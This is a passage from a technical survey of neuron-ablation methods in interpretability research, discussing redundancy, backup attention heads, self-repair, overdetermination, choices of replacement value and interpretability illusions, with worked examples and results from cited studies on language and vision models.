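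A single neuron is a usable unit of analysis if it sits in a layer with an elementwise nonlinearity, its effect is above the measurement floor, and the effect reappears on separate data. The neuron that switches answers between Austin and Texas is a good candidate. If twenty channels fail these tests individually but pass as a set, the result applies only to the set. It doesn't show what any one of them does, or whether a different twenty would have worked as well.

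For a feature that is spread over many neurons, a direction is the better unit. If $v$ is the feature's direction, with length 1, an experimenter can remove the feature by replacing $h$ with

$$h - (v\cdot h)\,v .$$

In the hundred-neuron example, this lowers the water reading from 1 to 0 and leaves the other 99 readings unchanged. Zeroing all hundred neurons would have erased every feature. Under superposition, the operation also removes part of any feature whose direction is not at right angles to $v$. A feature at 72 degrees to $v$, like a neighbour in the pentagon, keeps about 90% of its strength.

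The experimenter first has to find the direction, often by subtracting one average from another, as Elhage and colleagues illustrate with a gender direction computed from the vectors for "man" and "woman". On the Waterbirds training set, the difference between the averages for water and land backgrounds would also contain most of the difference between the birds, because waterbirds make up 85% of the images with water backgrounds and under 2% of those with land backgrounds. Removing that direction would damage the network's ability to recognise waterbirds. To isolate the background, the experimenter needs images in which both kinds of bird appear equally often on both backgrounds.

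## Redundancy: when removing a neuron that is used changes nothing

Removing a neuron can have no effect even when that neuron performs a whole function by itself, because another part of the network can perform the same function. This problem differs from distributed representation and from cancellation.

### Four claims about one neuron

When a researcher says that a neuron "matters" for recognising waterbirds, the statement can mean any of four things:

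- **It takes part.** The network uses the neuron's value to compute its output on this image.
- **It is necessary.** The network fails without it.
- **It is sufficient.** The neuron can produce the result alone.
- **It is unique.** Nothing else in the network could do the job.

In the four-neuron example, $h_1$ takes part in the computation and is sufficient to bring the first term to its cap. It is neither necessary nor unique, because $h_2$ can do the same. Single ablation tests only necessity, so a score of 0 for $h_1$ does not determine whether it takes part in the computation, is sufficient, or is unique.

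If the first term were $\min(h_1, h_2)$, both neurons would be necessary and neither would be sufficient. A neuron can also be necessary without being unique. The network may fail without it even though another neuron could do the same job, because nothing activates that other neuron. Khakzar and colleagues found sets of neurons that could produce a network's output although most of them had been inactive in the intact network.

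### Overdetermination

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two causes and each would have been enough alone. Suppose two fires reach a house at the same moment, and either could destroy it. A simple counterfactual test counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. The fires clearly destroyed the house, but neither passes this test, because the other would have destroyed it anyway.

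McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, suggest using the theory of "actual causality" for the same puzzle in language models. Joseph Halpern's book *Actual Causality* (2016) applies the counterfactual test while holding some other facts fixed. The version he first developed with Judea Pearl lets us suppose that the second fire is absent. Whether the house burns then depends on the first fire, so the first fire is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second. Halpern's later version lets us hold facts fixed only as they actually were. Removing one fire then makes no difference, but removing both does. The pair is therefore the cause, and each fire is part of it.

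Under the first version, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are each a cause of the output, while under the second, the pair is the cause and each neuron is part of it. Under both versions, a neuron can be used even if removing it has no effect.

A related case is preemption. Suppose a second arsonist stands by and will light a fire only if the first one fails. The first arsonist's fire burns the house down, but the house would have burned without it. If we remove the first fire and keep the second arsonist inactive, as he actually was, the house survives. The corresponding experiment on a network removes the neuron while holding its possible substitute at its value from the intact run.

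### Parallel copies

In the simplest kind of redundancy, two neurons compute the same thing and a later layer needs only one of them. If an experimenter removes one, the other already supplies what that layer needs, so nothing else in the network has to change.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) uses an imaginary model to show how redundancy can mislead. The model runs two identical circuits (sets of components that together perform a task) and answers correctly if either one works. An explanation that lists only one circuit therefore reproduces every answer. The missing circuit is revealed when the experimenter removes the listed one from both the explanation and the model, because the explanation then has nothing left while the model still works.

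Real models contain groups of neurons that partly replace one another. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons that work together in Llama-3.1-8B. They scored neurons on ten million prompts by the absolute value of gradient times activation. They then linked neurons that often scored highly on the same prompts and used the links to divide the neurons into "communities". One community has six neurons in six layers and, after "an", promotes words that begin with a vowel.

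They measured damage by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original next-token probabilities $p$ and the altered ones $q$:

$$D = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)} .$$

The divergence is 0 if the token probabilities don't change, and about 0.69 if the intervention halves the probability of every token that had a non-negligible probability before. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Zeroing six random neurons changed most predictions very little.

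Shilov and colleagues then measured every subset of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed their tests. They kept the other hidden units in those six layers at zero, except for four that are important on many kinds of prompt.

| Members of the community removed | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The neurons in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
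| The neurons in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except the neuron in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron produces most of the group's effect on its own, but removing it alone barely changes that effect. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 can together replace it, keeping the divergence at about 0.2 when the other four members are removed. Single-ablation scores for the six neurons would be nearly equal and would not reveal these differences.

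Another community has seven neurons that help the model repeat a name from earlier in the prompt, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Here, by contrast, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Researchers therefore have to measure redundancy separately for each community.

These numbers come from a model with nearly all the other hidden units in the relevant layers already removed. In the intact model, some of those units might compensate for the copying neuron, so removing it could do less damage than 7.37 suggests. Shilov and colleagues also chose prompts for which the model needed the community as a whole, so the figures show how the community works when the model depends on it.

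### Backup heads

Some parts contribute much more after another part has gone. Wang and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention layers. Each test sentence named two people, for instance Mary and John, then named John again as the giver of a drink and broke off before the recipient. The correct next word was "Mary". They measured the margin, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. (Such a score, before the model converts it to a probability, is called a logit.)

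The compensation happens as follows:

1. In the intact model, three "name-mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output.
2. The experimenter replaces their outputs with averages from sentences about unrelated names.
3. Eight other heads, the backups, now write the correct name more strongly.
4. The margin falls by only 5%.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same circuit again. Removing the three name-movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test for preemption, Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers but froze the backups at their outputs from the intact run, which lowered the margin by a further 0.57. The backups' response therefore helps preserve the answer.

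They also prove that scores computed on an intact model can miss a backup neuron. Suppose two neurons have the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when removed alone, but one is irrelevant while the other would take over if $h_1$ failed. Any score computed only from those three quantities must be the same for both. The theorem does not cover Neuron Shapley, which also tests each neuron after others have been removed.

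Gong and colleagues first remove a known set of components, then rank the others by how much their ablation effects grow. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Its main drawback is that the researcher must already know which components to remove. It was also much less accurate on a wider set of mechanisms, where its ranking had an average correlation of 0.12 with the measured compensation.

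### Self-repair by later layers

McGrath and colleagues found compensation between whole layers in a 7-billion-weight Chinchilla language model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer directly raised or lowered the score of the model's original answer.

A later attention layer often raised the answer's score more than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Some late feed-forward layers that had been lowering the score now lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

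Their toy model has an input $u$, a component $x = u$ and a later component $f$, with output

$$y = x + f, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u,\\ u & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $u = 2$, the intact network has $x = 2$ and $f = 0$, so $y = 2$. Setting $x$ to zero makes $f$ equal to 2, and $y$ is still 2. Single ablation gives $x$ a score of zero even though $x$ produced the entire output in the intact network.

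Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, also showed the Hydra effect, so dropout cannot be the only explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from several models and measured the effect on general text. The rest of the model usually compensated for only part of the loss, and the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it overcompensated, so removing a head improved the prediction.

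Part of the compensation comes from rescaling. Before computing its final scores, a language model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, which magnifies what remains. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head magnifies the rest by 2%. The new score is $9.5 \times 1.02 = 9.69$, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling can offset about 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat this figure as a rough guide.

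Individual neurons can also offset part of the effect of removing a head. For example, if a head adds 1.0 to the correct token's score and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this "anti-erasure". For one head in Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron in the last feed-forward layer compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

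The 2025 paper *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* also reports self-repair among the attention scores of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. These scores set how strongly one token influences another.

### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating parts already oppose a component before the experimenter removes it. In their view, ablation only releases this opposition and does not switch the parts on.

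They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues moved the core's activation in steps from its normal value (a dose of $\lambda = 1$) to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured how much a later unit $r$ supported the original answer. Within this range, the result was close to a straight line:

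$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda .$$

For example, let $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$. The unit's contribution is −1 in the intact model, where it opposes the answer, and +0.5 at the halfway point, $\lambda = 0$. The unit responds in proportion throughout the range, whereas a true switch would show no response over part of it and then a rise. An experimenter who saw only the values at these two points might conclude that the ablation had activated a backup.

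The core could influence 81 later units, including hidden neurons, single output channels of attention heads and directions derived from the weights. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at the doses in between fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

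This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the cases tested, but the main experiment covers only one task. Gong and colleagues' figures are partly consistent with the absence of a sudden switch, since the backup heads were already contributing 0.57 before the name-movers were removed. However, Gong and colleagues measure only what the heads write directly to the output, while Ahmad and colleagues also include effects that pass through later layers. A head can support the answer by the first measure and oppose it by the second.

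The disagreement affects how researchers should look for substitutes. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, researchers can look in the intact model for units that oppose the answer, and should avoid scores that discard the sign of an effect. To find a perfectly dormant backup, they would have to remove the main component first. In both cases, removing only the main component underestimates its importance.

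### Comparing joint and single removals

An experimenter can remove two neurons together and compare the damage with the sum of their separate effects. The result depends on how the neurons combine to produce an output of 1:

| How the two neurons combine | Effect of removing either one | Effect of removing both | Joint effect compared with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 1 | Larger |
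| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 1 | Equal |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | Half |

GPT-2 small follows the first pattern. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name-movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their individual effects.

"Redundancy" can also refer to the last pattern. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed features from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in cells. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as many rarely active features. Removing two related features together had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 0.59 times the sum.

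Kendiukhov concludes that each feature holds a sufficient copy of the information. The ratios of the joint effect to the sum of the individual effects do not support this. If the features backed each other up, removing them together would do more damage than the sum of removing each alone, so the ratio would be above 1. A ratio below 1 shows that removing the features causes overlapping damage, but the model may still be unable to lose one of them safely.

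### More than one explanation

If several sets of neurons can do a job, finding one of them does not rule out the others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits in this network could each compute XOR perfectly without the rest of it. Even for a single circuit, the activations fitted more than one assignment of logical steps to its neurons.

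*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports a similar pattern in large language models, where small circuits with very little overlap reproduce the same behaviour. This makes it less surprising that Eswar and colleagues found that two scores produced refusal through largely different rows.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three small language models on questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" If the model then preferred "Simba", Yavuz counted the answer as flipped.

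A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The last column below gives the number of questions with at least two flipping subsets that share no neurons.

| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped by separate subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons from the same layers never flipped an answer. The full group was rarely needed to flip one. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

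If changing subset A alone turns "Scar" into "Simba", and changing subset B alone does too, then the correct answer depends on both subsets keeping suitable values. There are two separate ways to produce "Simba", which is close to the opposite of the original answer having a backup. Yavuz's test shows that changing a subset is enough to change the answer, but it does not test whether the answer survives when a subset is removed.

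The number of separate subsets also depends on the model's confidence. Suppose A and B each reduce the margin by 2.5. If the original margin is 2, either alone can flip the answer, but if it is 4, only both together can. In Yavuz's data, separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped answers with margins below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with larger margins. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact contrast is exploratory.

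These counts cover only the 12 neurons selected for each question. Even if every two flipping subsets within that group overlap, the model may have an alternative elsewhere.

### Redundancy under distribution shift

Whether one neuron can replace another depends on the input. Suppose $h_1$ in the four-neuron example detects a waterbird's bill and $h_2$ detects water in the background. For a photo of a waterbird on water, both are active and removing $h_1$ changes nothing. For a photo of a waterbird on land, $h_2$ is inactive, so removing $h_1$ lowers the first term from 1 to 0.

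In the Waterbirds training set, about 5% of waterbirds appear on land. Removing $h_1$ therefore has an average effect of 0.05 on training images of waterbirds, which ranks it below $h_3$, whose effect is 0.1. In the test set, half of the waterbirds appear on land, so the average effect of removing $h_1$ rises to 0.5. This makes $h_1$, which looked unimportant on the training data, the most important neuron on the test data, even though the network is the same.

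Conversely, a neuron can be necessary on familiar images but replaceable on new ones. If the training photographs are mostly close-ups that leave out the feet, the network may depend on a neuron that detects the bill. If the new photographs show the whole bird, a neuron that detects webbed feet could take over when the bill neuron is removed.

There is some evidence from language models that the parts available to compensate vary with the input. Removing the whole "an" community had little effect on common expressions such as "to give you an", where the model can predict "example" from the phrase. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads in GPT-2 small sometimes copy names on more general text without any ablation, so "backup" describes a head's role on a particular kind of sentence. The neurons that compensate also vary between tokens. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among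 the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

None of these experiments removed the same neurons on both familiar and shifted data to compare how well the rest of the network compensated. The closest work concerns the name-copying circuit. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the correct name, so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They did not investigate how the circuit behaved on these sentences. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) evaluates the circuit on changed prompts, including some that repeat the correct name. It tests whether a known circuit generalises, but not whether its parts become harder or easier to replace.

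Such a comparison would also have to separate weaker compensation from lower confidence. The extra sentence reduced GPT-2 small's average margin from 3.55 to 1.23. Suppose removing a neuron lowers the margin by 1.5 on both kinds of sentence, even after the rest of the network has compensated. An answer with the average margin would stay correct on the original sentences but become wrong on the changed ones. The neuron would seem to become necessary under the shift, even though the network compensated equally well on both.

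## Ways of removing a neuron and how they change the answer

The number that an experimenter writes in place of a removed neuron's activation determines what the experiment tests. Let $h(x)$ be a neuron's activation on input $x$, split into two parts:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the neuron's average over a reference dataset and $\delta(x)$ is the part that varies between inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to describe ablations of attention heads. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. If a neuron averages 2.5 and has the value 2.6 on a photograph, zeroing changes it by 2.6 and mean ablation by 0.1.

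| Intervention | The "what if" it poses | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The neuron is silent on every input | None of the neuron's signal |
| Mean ablation | The neuron has its average value on every input | The constant part |
| Resample ablation | The neuron responds as it does to some other input | The constant part and the usual range of values |
| Noise ablation | The neuron's signal is unreliable | The original value, blurred |
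| Patching | The neuron responds as it does to one chosen input | Whatever the two inputs have in common |
| Removal and retraining | Training has to manage without the neuron | Whatever the other neurons can learn to do |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference data. If every reference image shows a bird, the part of the activation that signals "bird" remains. The same is true of a baseline taken from another input.

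Resampling is also a bigger disturbance than mean ablation. If a neuron's variance is $\sigma^2$, the expected squared change is $\sigma^2$ when its average replaces it and $2\sigma^2$ when its value on an unrelated input does, so the typical change is about 1.4 times as large. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, use this to explain why resampling did more damage than mean ablation in seven of the twelve blocks they tested in an image classifier. (A block is a much larger unit than a neuron.)

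*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero has no special status as a neutral value, and researchers have proposed other constants. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the constant that keeps the model's loss lowest. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama use the neuron's most common value, a method they call peak ablation. When they replaced a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 51% with peak values, 50% with means and 48% with zeros. When they used activations from random or machine-generated text instead, accuracy fell to between 18% and 27%. In a vision transformer, the three constants did about equally well.

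Zero and mean ablation should agree when a neuron's average activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on tests of grammar. The resulting accuracy drops correlated at 0.988 or higher in five language models whose average activations were near zero, but at only 0.54 in GPT-2, whose averages were often not near zero.

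### Twelve neurons whose values hardly change

Yavuz found a case where the two methods disagree completely. It comes from Study 1, a simpler experiment that preceded the ones on two-step questions. The small language model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". The margin here is the difference between the scores of the two option letters.

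Yavuz zeroed every neuron in two layers, one at a time, at the last token of the prompt. The twelve selected neurons were the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by gradient times activation. They passed the usual checks:

- Zeroing all twelve lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers changed it by about 0%.
- The effects added up. The sum of the single-neuron effects predicted the effect of all 4,096 subsets almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$), and no pair of neurons interacted noticeably.
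- The effects transferred. Subsets that had a large effect on one question also had a large effect on its rephrasings, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. On ten new questions, zeroing the same twelve neurons lowered the margin by 24%.
- The same neuron was the strongest for all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options.

Yavuz then kept the same twelve neurons and changed what replaced their values.

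| Replacement | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |

The neurons had a median magnitude of 2.53 but typically differed from their average on other questions by only 0.12. Zeroing them therefore changed their values by about twenty times their normal variation. The model's answer depended on a nearly constant signal, and there was no evidence that this signal was related to Paris or the letter A.

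The group passed these checks, as one would expect if each neuron added a fixed amount to the margin. The losses from removing the neurons would then add up and be much the same on every question. Selecting neurons by the effect of zeroing them also favours those that add large constant amounts.

The random-neuron control can't reveal the problem because it changes only which neurons are zeroed. Suppose a selected neuron is always close to 2.5, a random neuron is always close to 0.02, and both have an outgoing weight of 0.1. Zeroing them lowers the margin by 0.25 and 0.002, so the selected neuron's effect is more than a hundred times larger, even though neither neuron carries any information about the question. A content-matched control keeps the same neurons but replaces their values with values from comparable inputs. Here, that would barely change the margin, which shows that the effect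 of zeroing came from removing the constant.

The twelve neurons may still be useful despite this result. All the replacement values came from questions about capitals in the same format, so the constant could encode something those questions share, such as "answer with a letter". Testing this would require replacement values from a different kind of prompt.

A content-matched control can also give a positive result. On Yavuz's two-step questions, giving the neurons selected by zeroing in Qwen3-1.7B values from an unrelated question lowered the margin by a median of 137% of its original size, about as much as setting them to zero (131%). Patching from the question about the first step had a more specific effect. Across the three models, it typically raised the score of the intermediate answer ("Simba") by 4.1 and lowered that of the correct answer ("Scar") by 3.7, while zeroing mainly lowered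 the correct answer's score. But patching the same neurons from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the margin, so part of the effect was general disruption.

### Damage from an unfamiliar state

Ablating a neuron may give later layers input unlike any they received in training. Accuracy may then fall even if the neuron carried little information. Pochinkov and colleagues describe the damage as the sum of lost information and added "noise".

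Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be for pixels. They replaced a random 90% of each ImageNet image with a constant colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact images fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, while networks trained from scratch on the altered images reached 63.5%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, although the original network could not use it.

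Their answer is a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by an importance score.
2. Replace the top-ranked share with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss after removing randomly chosen pixels.

The equivalent for neurons is to delete them and retrain the remaining network. Retraining lets the network adapt to the deletion, but Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the scores. If a bird classifier relies on a channel that detects water, deleting the channel and retraining may teach another channel to detect water. Accuracy would recover, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the original network didn't need the first channel.

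An artificial dataset in the same paper illustrates this problem, though Hooker and colleagues use it to argue for retraining. Each example has 16 numbers,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

and the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ differ from zero, so the other twelve numbers carry no information about the label. Removing those twelve from a linear model nevertheless damages it quickly unless one retrains it. Hooker and colleagues treat this as a failure of the test without retraining. But the noise $\eta$ appears in all 16 numbers, and the best linear model gives the twelve uninformative ones non-zero weights because they help to cancel the noise in the other four. The original model really does use them. A retrained model can cancel the noise within the four that remain, so its accuracy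 holds up. Retraining tests whether the task needs a feature, which is a different question from whether a particular network uses it.

ROAR also has problems as a benchmark. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to how blurry the importance maps are.

Eswar and colleagues answer the objection without retraining. They argue that any general disruption from zeroing is the same for high-ranked and low-ranked rows, so it cancels out in their validity gap. They also cite the layer-matched controls, the edited models' remaining performance, and the absence of such a gap with random rankings.

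The subtraction works only if both removals disturb the network equally. Zeroing high-ranked rows may disturb it more, because those rows may have larger outputs or sit in more sensitive layers. Study 1 is a clear example, since the selected neurons differed from the random ones mainly in the effect of a constant. A random ranking has no such bias, so the lack of a gap there doesn't rule this problem out. The layer-matched control is better evidence, but it matches depth and not the size of the disturbance.

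Kousar and Zia do match the size of the disturbance. They replace a block's output with its mean and record the change in each channel. They then run the intact network again and add the same changes with the channels shuffled. This disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed. The last column below shows the results from ten shuffles.

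| Part of the network | Accuracy lost, mean ablation (points) | Accuracy lost, shuffled change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, its most damaging single block | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| DeiT-Small, second attention layer | 9.7 | 5.4 |
| DeiT-Small, first attention layer | 1.4 | 10.1 |
| MambaVision-T, all six attention blocks together | 20.6 | 7.8 |

In MambaVision-T, a meaningless change of the same size does at least as much harm as ablating the block in the first row, so the position is fragile, though an ordinary analysis would call this block the most important in the model. In DeiT-Small's second layer and in the group of six blocks, mean ablation does much more damage than the shuffle, so the content matters there. For the group, Kousar and Zia applied the same shuffle to all the blocks in each stage, which keeps their changes aligned. The third row shows a possible problem with the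 control itself. Shuffling can put a large change into a channel that normally varies little, which may be more unusual for the model than the ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore also reversed the signs of randomly chosen channels, which keeps each channel's change the same size, and reached the same conclusions for MambaVision-T.

For neurons, a size-matched control in Study 1 would have moved each random neuron by about 2.5 instead of setting it to zero.

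Another control makes a change elsewhere that pushes activations equally far from normal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) altered activations at one token position in the language model Gemma 3, which changed the confidence that the model stated. Interventions at the next position moved activations about as far from normal but had a markedly different effect. The paper concludes that abnormal activations alone don't explain the result. This is good evidence against a general disruption, but Kousar and Zia's results show that equal disturbances can cause different amounts of damage simply because one position is more fragile.

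### Right answers through the wrong route

Using realistic values for each neuron does not guarantee a realistic combination. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two neurons whose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Patching the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which never occurs naturally because it lies 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that patching can produce such combinations unless the natural activations fill a box whose sides are parallel to the neuron axes.

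They also found divergence in practice with three common methods, but do not consider all of it harmful. If later layers don't respond to the unnatural part of a change, that part doesn't affect the output. Divergence is harmful when the intervention switches on a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

In their example, a hidden unit computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

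and is 0 on every natural input of classes A and B. One class B input has activations (0, 0, 1, 0). An experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The hidden unit rises to 0.5 and the network now answers "A". The intervention appears to have found the difference between the classes, but natural class A inputs never use this unit. (The other class B input in the example also changes to "A", through a unit that class A does use.)

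Grant and colleagues propose a penalty for interventions that researchers train, such as a search for the direction that carries a variable. The penalty pulls the altered activations towards the average of natural activations that have the intended property. In a language model with 7 billion weights, it reduced divergence from natural activations without making the intervention less successful. On synthetic data, directions trained using only a version of the penalty also transferred better to unfamiliar classes. The penalty can't help when a researcher zeroes a neuron, because that intervention has nothing to train. It also reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues say they have no general way to tell them apart.

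Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models and checking that the pathways stayed silent on every benchmark prompt. Distance from natural activations at the site of the intervention was a poor indicator that an intervention had worked through a planted pathway. On a task about "he" and "she", successful interventions that used a planted pathway were usually closer to the nearest natural activation than successful interventions that did not.

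It worked much better to limit each later neuron to its natural range and measure how much of the answer disappeared. But this method was unreliable when the pathway combined individually normal neuron values in an unnatural way. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of trained intervention, which Liu and Chen had barred from using the directions most likely to carry the answer. The risk seems greatest when an optimiser searches for an intervention that works.

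Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described an early case in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* In their example, $h_1$ is 1 or −1 depending on a feature but has no effect on the output, while $h_2$ affects the output but is always 0. Patching both neurons from a source with (1, 0) into a target with (−1, 0) doesn't change the output. Patching only along the diagonal between the two axes turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), which changes the output because $h_2$ is no longer 0. The direction seems to control the feature, although the network never uses it that way.

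Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) revisits one of those examples, in which patching one direction in a feed-forward layer lowered the margin by 46.7%, compared with −8% for patching the whole layer. When a part has a much larger effect than the whole, the intervention is probably creating an effect that the network doesn't normally produce. Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone would not create this illusion, because $h_1$ has no effect and $h_2$ has the same value for both inputs.

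### Corruption and metric

Patching experiments also need a way to corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding strong random noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" with replacing them by "Colosseum". They restored the original activations in a few layers of GPT-2 XL at a time and measured how far the answer "Paris" recovered. With noise, recovery showed a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as with replacement. In GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit, they identified different attention heads with each corruption. One early head that normally helps appeared harmful under noise, perhaps because the noise had disrupted its normal behaviour.

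The choice of metric also affects which components seem important. If corrupting the prompt has lowered the probability of "Paris" to 0.01, a component that suppresses "Paris" can lower it by at most another 0.01, so a researcher may overlook that component. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend measuring the difference between answers' scores. They also recommend corrupting the prompt by replacing words instead of adding noise.

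Not all later studies find such sensitivity to the ablation method. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for each of several domains in Qwen2.5-32B. Removing a domain's own neurons always did more damage than removing other domains' neurons, whether the replacement values were zeros, means or values from altered inputs. But the choice of metric can still reverse a result. For the last attention block of MambaVision-T, Kousar and Zia found that mean ablation did more harm to accuracy than the shuffled change, but less to the probability of the correct class.

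*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) preferred zero ablation partly because mean ablation gave more variable results. Consistency is a weak reason to choose a method, since zeroing gave very consistent results in Study 1 by removing a constant.

### Which data should supply the replacement

In studies of distribution shift, researchers must also choose which dataset to take the mean or resampled value from, because the original and shifted data may give very different values.

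Suppose a neuron's activation $h$ averages 2.0 on original images and 0.5 on shifted ones. Let the classifier's margin for the correct class be $h + r$, where $r$ is the contribution of everything else and averages 1.0 on both sets.

| Value written in place of $h$ | Average margin, original images | Average margin, shifted images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
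| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2.0, the original mean | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.5, the shifted mean | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
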